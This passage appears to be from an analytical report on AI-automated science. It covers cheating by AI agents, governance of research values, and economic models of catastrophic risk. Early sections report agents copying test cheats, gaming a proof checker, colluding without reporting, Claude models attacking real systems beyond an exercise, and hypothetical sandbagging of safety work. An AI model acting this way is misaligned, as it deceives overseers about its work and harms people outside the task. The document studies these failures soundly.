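Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports a similar result from an informal trial. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, copied a planted cheat in none of 200 runs, though it didn't remove the cheat either. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than an OpenAI model did.

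Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. A case at Google DeepMind came closer to real research. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a way to make the checker accept false proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. In all, 14% of the agents cheated. The weak point was the way people had set up the check, which matters because formal checking is the main reason to trust AI in mathematics.

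### The view that these are engineering faults

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and attribute it entirely to badly built tests. On this view, agents exploit a score because it is flawed, and the remedy is to repair the test and close the network connection. Vaid's results give this view some support, since removing one sentence from the instructions prevented most of the early cheating.

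In four incidents, Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that attacks a real computer because it believes the computer is part of an exercise has made a factual mistake. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company later walked that letter back.

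In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic later blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. One of the cases involved no configuration error, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

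An open connection explains how an agent got out, but not what it did next. If the sceptics are right that the incidents are ordinary faults, they should become rarer and milder as companies repair their tests, even while models get better. But if training produces agents that pursue a score by whatever means they can find, more capable agents will keep finding new routes as repairs close the old ones. A few years of incident reports could show which explanation is right, provided that companies publish them.

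### How dangerous the models of 2026 were

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

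METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

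The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers judged the risk low because they thought the last step of Karnofsky's argument, the one about capability, did not yet hold. Companies that automate research are trying to build that capability, so a low risk in July 2026 is a poor guide to the risk from much more capable AI researchers.

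### Whether AI could do the safety research

The best reply to these worries is that AI researchers could also work on making AI safe. If automation gives the world a thousand times as many researchers, some of them can look for unintended objectives, design better training scores and test safeguards. OpenAI justifies its automated researcher partly with this argument. A society that refused to automate science would go without these extra safety researchers.

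Anthropic already uses AI for some safety work. After it discovered the incidents with Claude, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which were too many for any human team to read. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. An earlier search, which also relied on AI agents, had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. People discovered this only because they were assembling files for METR.

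The plan first requires output that people can trust. A misaligned AI researcher could covertly sabotage safety research by doing slightly worse work than it is capable of on many tasks, which is called sandbagging. Human researchers often produce weak work too, so people might not suspect anything.

People can check some of an AI system's safety research themselves instead of trusting it. When the system finds a security hole or an example of another model lying, a person can confirm it. Claims that a model is safe are much harder to confirm. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to about 300 failures in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

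Critics call the plan circular for this reason. People want AI researchers to discover how to make AI trustworthy, but they need trustworthy AI researchers before they can rely on what those researchers find. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, for example, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, although Claude is one of the models being assessed. Such a review may find real errors, but a favourable one adds little reassurance.

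Defenders can answer that nobody has to trust a powerful system at the start. People could use today's models to help make slightly stronger ones safe, check the result, and repeat. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives some support to the first step. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. This approach avoids the circularity only as long as people can check each step, which gets harder as the research goes beyond what they understand.

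Safety research must also gain more from automation than capability research does. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous AI is four years away and making AI safe would take six. If automation speeds up both kinds of research tenfold, dangerous AI arrives after about five months and a way to make it safe after about seven. Safety research would have to speed up more than one and a half times as much as capability research to finish first.

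Automating research may speed up capabilities more than safety. AI progresses fastest where a computer can score the answer, which is common in capability research but not possible for the hardest safety questions. Some safety methods also make models more useful, which brings in money for further capability research.

Human checking adds a delay that automation doesn't shorten. If safety research went 20 times faster and capability research 10 times faster, the solution would arrive after less than four months, just before the danger. Three months of human review would make it late again. A company could skip the review and trust the machines, or it could limit capability research to a fivefold speed-up, which would put the danger almost ten months away and leave time for people to check the work.

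## Whose values guide research that machines do

People might object to an AI system's research even if it followed its instructions perfectly and reported only true results. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on and which questions deserve a laboratory's time, and both decisions depend on people's values as well as the facts.

### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Many philosophers of science used to think that values affected only whether a society pays for science and which problems scientists pick, and that evidence alone governed the rest. Rudner argued that since no hypothesis is ever certain, scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer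 should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Suppose that two committees must decide whether to allow a chemical in food packaging. They agree that it would make 100 people seriously ill if it is harmful, and that banning it would waste $10 million if it is harmless. But the first committee counts each illness as a loss of $400,000, and the second counts it as $9.9 million. Let p be the probability that the chemical is harmful, H the cost of wrongly approving it and B the cost of wrongly banning it. Approval has the lower expected cost when p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, which means:

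p < B / (B + H)

If the evidence puts p at 5%, the committees reach opposite decisions:

| | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly approving (H) | $40 million | $990 million |
| Approves if p is below | 20% | 1% |
| Expected cost of approving | $2 million | $49.5 million |
| Expected cost of banning | $9.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Decision | Approve | Ban |

The committees agree on every fact about the chemical. More research could still end their dispute, because both would approve if p fell to 0.5%. But it would not show which committee values health correctly.

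Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the 5% and leave the decision to others. The same evidence about a batch of polio vaccine might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and a scientific law bears on so many decisions that no single standard of evidence would suit them all. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. That is correct, but it does little to weaken Jeffrey's argument, because a rough figure is good enough unless it is close to somebody's threshold for acting.

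Douglas (2000) raised a better objection to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Long before scientists have a probability to report, they choose a method, decide which data to trust and pick background assumptions. They must decide, for instance, whether a borderline tissue sample counts as a tumour. A mistake in any of these choices can hurt people, and the officials who receive the result never see most of the choices.

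One such choice is the significance level, which sets how often a test wrongly flags a harmless chemical. Suppose an automated laboratory tests 10,000 chemicals, of which 1,000 cause cancer. If it catches 80% of the harmful chemicals at the usual 5% level, it misses 200 of them and wrongly flags 450 harmless ones. At a 1% level, a typical test of this kind would wrongly flag only 90 but miss about 440. Reducing both errors requires a better test, such as one that uses more animals.

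Douglas notes that human scientists often leave this setting to habit or to their software. But laboratories have different habits, and rivals can criticise each other's. If one AI system ran most of the tests, a default that nobody had discussed could determine how many carcinogens go undetected across an industry.

People can reduce this problem by setting the thresholds before the research starts. A regulator could instruct the system to approve a chemical only if p is below 1%, and to count borderline samples as tumours. For routine tests this could work better than current practice, because the values would be written down where the public can object to them. Rudner similarly thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgments, and that denying they make such judgments leaves part of the scientific method out of control.

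Setting thresholds in advance works less well in open-ended research, where an agent faces choices that nobody foresaw, such as whether to discard readings from a faulty sensor. Machines have an advantage here because they can easily repeat an analysis. Five yes-or-no choices give 32 versions of the analysis, and an agent could run them all and report which choices change whether the result crosses a threshold. People would then have to make only those choices. They still would not learn what the agent might have found in experiments it chose not to run.

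Somebody also has to be accountable for the threshold. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life must stay under human oversight, and that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). A minister can question a regulator who adopted a limit of 1%, but there may be nobody to question if the limit was a software default.

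### Who chooses the questions

AI makes hypotheses easy to generate, but laboratories, money and volunteers for trials remain scarce. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose an economy in which AI agents and human scientists from different institutions negotiate and pay for these resources. They want its designers to steer research towards the public good, and they accept that money cannot measure every outcome.

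Left to itself, this kind of market would favour research for people who can pay. Suppose a laboratory can take on only one of two projects. A baldness treatment would earn $1 billion, while a drug for a parasitic disease would save 20,000 lives a year but earn $50 million, because the patients are poor. The baldness treatment would win the auction because it would earn more. Governments and charities could bid on behalf of the poor patients, as they already do when they fund research on neglected diseases, but they would first have to decide how much they would pay to save those lives.

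A formal calculation doesn't remove the disagreement. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, argues that no way of valuing research is reliable or universally acceptable, so estimates of its benefits should inform a debate without deciding it. His main case began in 2011, when virologists announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread easily between mammals to learn how easily the virus could become a greater threat on its own. An American advisory board recommended leaving the methods out of the published papers. A World Health Organization panel recommended full publication, and the board changed its mind within four months of its first decision. A formal analysis of risks and benefits, commissioned for the debate, didn't end it.

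Some of that dispute was about facts, since estimates of H5N1's fatality rate among infected people ranged from 1% to 60%. But even with an exact figure, the board would have had to decide how much danger to accept in return for the knowledge.

Musslick and colleagues conclude that people should always be involved in judging whether research serves society, because society's needs keep changing. This is a good reason for people to choose the aims of research, though it gives them little reason to do the experiments themselves.

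A public dispute in November 2026 also concerned the line between aims and tasks. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours giving up human free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Choosing a research agenda falls between the two. Voters don't choose most research questions today, but an AI system that chose them for a whole country would be deciding whose illnesses to treat first.

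For now, companies make many of these choices. AI firms have put huge resources into proving theorems because they see mathematics as a step towards more general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. That is a reasonable commercial aim, but it favours famous problems that show what a model can do over problems whose solutions would help other mathematicians.

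### Control by one company or state

Large research programmes have always needed many willing people. A government that wants a new weapon has to recruit scientists, who can refuse, resign or warn the public. With automated researchers, it would need far fewer scientists. So would a company that wanted to hide evidence that its product is dangerous.

Faster research also makes a lead more valuable. If research went ten times faster, a laboratory six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to five years of progress at today's speed. Slow physical steps would reduce the advantage, because a company may discover a better battery in a week and still need years to build the factory. Such steps would matter much less for discoveries in software or mathematics.

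A quarrel over the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow shows some problems with depending on a few companies. On 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published important progress on a question about these equations. The next day, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the related Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. According to *数学在被毁灭？* ("Is mathematics being destroyed?"), a 2026 article in the Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of increasing its efforts after hearing of his and Alpöge's progress. He had also put unpublished drafts into OpenAI's coding tool and suspected that its model had used them. OpenAI denied this but admitted it could not completely rule out that users' data had played an indirect role in training.

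Nobody has shown that OpenAI's model used Buckmaster's drafts, but outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI holds the records. A scientist who suspects a rival university of copying can at least ask an independent committee to examine the notebooks.

Mathematicians had raised the wider issue in June, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a report from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, lists some of the questions behind it, including what happens when a proof comes from a company's model that academics cannot use, and who is responsible for its errors. The Next Web reported that the declaration's supporters asked governments for much more oversight of the AI industry and for public computing as an alternative to company systems.

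Public computing would let universities study questions that companies ignore, but it would not give them a model as good as the best private ones. If one ministry controlled all the public computing, power would merely move from companies to the state. Astronomers partly solve this problem by having committees of scientists allocate observing time on many publicly funded telescopes.

### Rival systems with different goals

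Spreading automated research among many owners prevents any one of them from controlling it, but it creates a different danger. Karnofsky warns that AI systems with different goals might come into conflict while people only partly control them, which could lead to general chaos and possibly a very bad long-run outcome.

Such conflicts can arise even when systems pursue the objectives their owners intended, because the owners may disagree. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between agents that share an objective, agents that only need to avoid interfering with each other, and agents whose objectives are incompatible. If two companies' systems need the same microscope, they can take turns or pay for time. But if one state tells its system to make submarines impossible to find, and another tells its system to find them, only one can succeed. Prices and contracts can resolve the conflict over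 the microscope but do little to resolve the one over submarines.

Automation could make the submarine contest more dangerous, because leaders would have less time to negotiate between one invention and the next. Any agreement is also harder to keep when a government only partly controls its AI systems. If two governments promise to stop, but one cannot reliably stop its own systems, the other has little reason to keep its promise, even if it believes the first is sincere.

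Karnofsky offers this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is. Rival companies already have opposed goals, but they rarely go further than suing each other, because courts and police have authority over them. Automated research within one country could stay under the same laws. No such authority exists between states, so his warning is most plausible there.

Rivalry might also protect people if each system watches the others and reports misconduct. The agents that OpenAI tested in July 2026 give reason to doubt this, because they helped one another cheat and there is no evidence that any of them tried to report it. But they were copies working for the same company, so systems from rival owners might behave differently.

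### The mathematicians' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze, Pierre Deligne and Maryna Viazovska. Their discussions had begun only about a week earlier, and OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement came during them. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

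The medallists' main argument is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians have long treated famous problems as landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. If AI companies pursue solutions as a benchmark, they may get solutions that add little understanding, much as training a model on a badly designed score can raise the score without producing the intended behaviour. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper explanation or credit to earlier work. They fear that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

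The signatories do not ask for a ban, and they accept that AI could speed up real understanding. They ask mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently, but propose no specific rules. One of them, Stanislav Smirnov, told 中国新闻周刊 that friends had compared complaining mathematicians to labourers replaced by a mechanical digger. He thought the better comparison was an archaeological site, where a digger is faster but may destroy what people came to find.

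Tao's signature attracted attention because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. He now describes companies as racing to build powerful autonomous AI regardless of its value to society, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He is closer to the first group and did not want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem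 and discovered some facts about sequences that later made his lessons easier.

Proofs and Prompts published replies from two other critics in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he points out that universities have for decades rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand a change. He also doubts that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without getting better at the rest of mathematics.

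Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further and calls understanding in some sense a luxury. He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they do not fully understand. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages, and no one person can fully absorb it. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

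The comparison with longitude works for results that people only want to use. A sailor needs a position and has no reason to care how the receiver found it. The comparison works less well for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026, two months after the declaration. Mathematicians already assumed the hypothesis was true and hoped a proof would teach them why. The Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the proof as correct, but nobody can explain it from beginning to end. If Doğan is right about AI's abilities, AI may soon help explain such proofs, which would answer much of the medallists' complaint.

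### Whether it matters who makes the discovery

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, made a more personal appeal in *Please, Don't Automate Science!* (2025). At a panel on AI for science, he had told speakers who hoped to replace people at every stage of research that their project was evil. He argued that it would take away work that researchers love and that gives their lives meaning. When a panellist asked whether he would put the joy of research before a cure for cancer, Togelius replied that people would cure cancer eventually. In his view, curing it sooner was not worth it if people could never contribute to science again.

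The usual answer is that patients need a cure and do not care who finds it. Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year and automated research would cure it five years sooner. Keeping the work for human scientists would then lead to up to 2.5 million more deaths. However much research means to scientists, it is hard to see how they could justify those deaths to the patients.

The answer is much weaker where nobody urgently needs the result. Learning how the first galaxies formed will save no lives, and most of its value lies in people knowing it. If a machine worked it out and no one understood the explanation, people would gain little.

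Automation doesn't have to stop people from doing science either. Millions of people still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players for decades. But chess players don't need to discover anything new, whereas Togelius wants scientists to be able to add to human knowledge. Funders also may not pay people to do research that a machine can do faster. Those who see research as a source of meaning would therefore have to defend it partly as culture, as supporters of music and art already do.

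Human understanding also has practical value, whether or not anyone enjoys research. People have to know a field fairly well to choose sensible thresholds for its evidence or to judge which of its questions deserve money. If no human understood toxicology, the two committees could still argue about the value of preventing an illness, but neither could judge whether the 5% was right. Governments that get their discoveries from machines would still have good reason to pay some people to learn how those discoveries work.

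## Models that weigh growth and health against catastrophe

Weighing higher incomes and new cures against a small chance of extinction requires measuring both in the same unit. The economists Charles Jones of Stanford University and Matt Clancy of Open Philanthropy have each tried to do this. Jones modelled an AI that speeds up growth and might kill everyone. Clancy modelled ordinary science, which makes people richer and healthier but might also lead to new biological weapons. The answer varies widely with a few assumptions, so neither model settles the question, but both are useful for identifying those assumptions.

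### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that society can switch on an AI that takes over much of the work of innovation. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. People survive with probability e^(−δT). If they do, they consume c = c₀ × e^(gT) every year from then on, where c₀ is consumption today. Expected welfare is then proportional to:

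e^(−δT) × u(c)

Here u(c) is utility, the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consumption c, and being dead counts as zero. Running the AI for one more year costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility. Society should stop when the cost has caught up with the gain:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

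v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6 in the United States today. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

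The AI is therefore worth starting only if g is more than six times δ. At a risk of 1% a year, growth has to exceed 6%, three times the American average of the past 150 years. If slow experiments and other bottlenecks held growth to 5%, the AI would not be worth starting at that risk. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that such weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because someone who uses AI to damage a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm. That would lower g and raise δ in the formula.

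Jones assumes growth of 10% a year, a deliberately generous figure for AI. How long society should run the AI then depends on how fast v rises as people get richer, which depends on their risk aversion, γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value.

When γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount. If today's consumption is 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c. At a risk of 1% a year, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until ln c reaches 4, when people consume about 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Under Jones's rule, people should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v(c) of 6, so the AI should never start.

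When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the one before. Utility is now 7 − 1/c, so v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years to run AI if δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | If δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | Never start |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | Never start |
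| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | Never start |

Jones made up the 1% and 2% for illustration. Nobody can measure the danger of future AI well enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, yet with γ at 1 that difference changes the model's answer from 40 years to none. This is a good reason not to take any single answer from the model as advice.

People would also disagree even if they knew the exact risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse a risk of 1%. Poor people have more to gain from growth if they get their share, so poor and rich countries might reasonably vote in opposite ways.

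The model also inflates the benefit of AI by assuming that growth stops without it. A forum post that extends *The AI Dilemma* instead assumes ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over time. With γ very close to 1 and a risk of 1%, these changes cut the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, they make the AI not worth starting at any ordinary discount rate. The case for AI weakens because it adds only 8 percentage points to growth, and because extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway.

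### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones also built a model with one decision, whether to adopt AI permanently or never, and a one-time risk of extinction upon adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk at which adopting AI would still be worthwhile. "Infinite consumption" represents the most extreme forecast of explosive growth.

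| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk. Utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Someone offered a jump from 6 to 7 should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, about 14%. Ordinary growth would provide roughly half of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

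Years of life have no such ceiling. Jones discounts each future year by 1%, and people also face a 1% chance of dying each year, so a stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A person could then accept a 25% risk of losing everything and be no worse off. Extra consumption raises that acceptable risk by only a few percentage points. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units".

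Even if AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, Jones's formula with γ at 2 would put the limit at almost 10%, about double the limit for growth alone. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So anyone with a γ of 2 who accepts those estimates should refuse AI that only makes people richer, but might accept AI that also makes them live much longer.

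Medicine is therefore the most important benefit in the comparison and, given the record of AI-designed drugs so far, one of the least certain. Jones's larger gain amounts to doubling life expectancy to 200 years. His model also holds the death rate constant without AI, but world life expectancy rose by about four months a year for several decades, so some of the gain he credits to AI would have come anyway.

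A lower discount rate makes the results more extreme. A society that gives more weight to the future has more to lose from extinction, so when Jones lowers the rate, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises to 91%. The discount and death rates now combine to 0.55% without AI, which makes the stream of future years worth about 180 years, and to 0.05% with AI, which makes it worth about 2,000.

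That 91% depends on the assumption that people who refuse AI never find another way to live longer. If slower research would achieve the same lifespans a century later, a patient society that refused AI would lose one century of longer lives, which is little compared with a future of thousands of years. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

He also admits that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. But if 10% of people died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, and many people would accept far less risk of extinction.

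### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If companies are going to build the AI anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same $10 million value of life. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

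Jones derives a rule for the share of income, s, to spend on safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the risk of extinction.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption.

With a cautious η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the best amount to spend is about 1.8% of income. A fuller version of the model, in which society spends for ten years before the danger arrives, gives 15.8% a year. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The average was 8.1% a year, but the best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. These figures leave out future generations, and giving them a modest weight raises the average to 18.4%.

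The higher figures seem to be miscalculated. In the main case, Jones assumes that spending a year's output would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's output is $85,000 per person. Under these assumptions, even the first dollar of safety spending would not pay for itself. The calculation appears to count only one year of spending as a cost, although the spending continues for ten years.

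Spending less is easier to defend. Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person and would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to just over 0.9%. A reduction of that size seems plausible if the first safety measures are the cheapest, though nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

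Jones now recommends spending at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year, and told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He thinks competition keeps companies from spending that much on their own, partly because each laboratory believes it might be safer than its rivals. Jones assumes in all his calculations that a single planner weighs everybody's interests, though no such planner exists.

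### One year of science against one year of danger

Clancy's question came out of his job funding reforms that make science more productive. He explained the worry to 80,000 Hours with an example. If reforms put science a year ahead of where it would have been after a decade, a cheap method of engineering viruses due in year ten would arrive in year nine. If AI able to defend against such viruses arrived in year ten, the reforms would have created a year of danger that people would otherwise have avoided.

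He defines the "time of perils" as the period when science has made catastrophe possible but reliable protection does not yet exist. In his model, the time of perils raises everyone's annual chance of dying by d. Pausing all science for one year would delay the start of this period by a year, but people would lose what that year's science would have added to their income and health.

Clancy gives a simplified version in which a parent cares about one child and one grandchild. The child is born just as the time of perils would begin. One more year of danger brings a probability d that the child dies, in which case the grandchild never lives either. If each life is worth U, the expected loss is 2dU. Research takes decades to pay off, so only the grandchild benefits from the extra year of science. Let x be the proportion by which higher income improves the grandchild's life, and y the proportion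 by which better health does. Science and danger balance when:

2dU = (x + y)U, or d = (x + y)/2

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. He treats a healthy year of life as worth two units of log income, so x is 0.25% divided by 2, or 0.125%. For y, he attributes 56% of the yearly rise in life expectancy to science, which adds about 0.19 years to a life expectancy of 72.8, or 0.26%. The break-even value of d is therefore about 0.19% a year.

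The full model covers the whole world population and gives similar results. In Clancy's first version, from 2023, the benefits of science outweighed the harms as long as the new dangers killed less than an extra 0.2% to 0.5% of people a year. A later version lowered that threshold to between 0.13% and 0.15%. For scale, COVID-19 killed roughly 0.1% of the world's population in 2021.

Clancy assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of income, the assumption that made Jones's model most tolerant of risk. The choice matters less in Clancy's model because two thirds of the benefit comes from health. If higher incomes were worth nothing, the break-even in the simple version would still be 0.13%.

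### Superforecasters and experts

Clancy used the 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate the size of the danger. Its participants included up to 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, and 14 biosecurity specialists. The two groups still disagreed greatly after reading each other's arguments.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per year in the time of perils | 0.0021% of people | 0.0385% of people |
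| Extinction risk per year | 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) | 0.023% (1 in 4,375) |
| Value of the future above which pausing is better, first version | 66,500 to 178,000 years | 400 to 1,000 years |
| The same, later version | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 470 years |

Clancy derived the figures in the first two rows from the tournament's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. His estimates imply that the time of perils begins around 2038.

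The specialists forecast about 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters, but even the specialists' figure is well below the break-even. Their figure is equivalent to one more pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years. In the later version, deaths on that scale would cancel almost a third of the benefits of science. If extinction were impossible, faster science would therefore do more good than harm under both groups' forecasts.

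The estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 140, and here that difference determines whether pausing science is better. Clancy measures the value of humanity's long-run future in years of the whole world's present welfare. His break-even figures imply that one extra year of science is worth between about one and eight weeks of that welfare. Suppose it is worth 11 days, or 0.03 years. If the extra year brings a 1-in-625,000 chance of extinction, pausing is better only when the future is worth more than 0.03 × 625,000, or about 19,000 years. If the chance is 1 in 4,375, pausing is better even when the future is worth only a few hundred years.

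Clancy sides with the superforecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, and so perhaps understood the arguments best, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those who worried most about AI also seemed pessimistic in general. The most worried third put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, at 0.14% by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third, even though AI has no bearing on such events. The specialists' past forecasts of biological attacks were also a little too gloomy, but that record covers only one decade and one actual attack.

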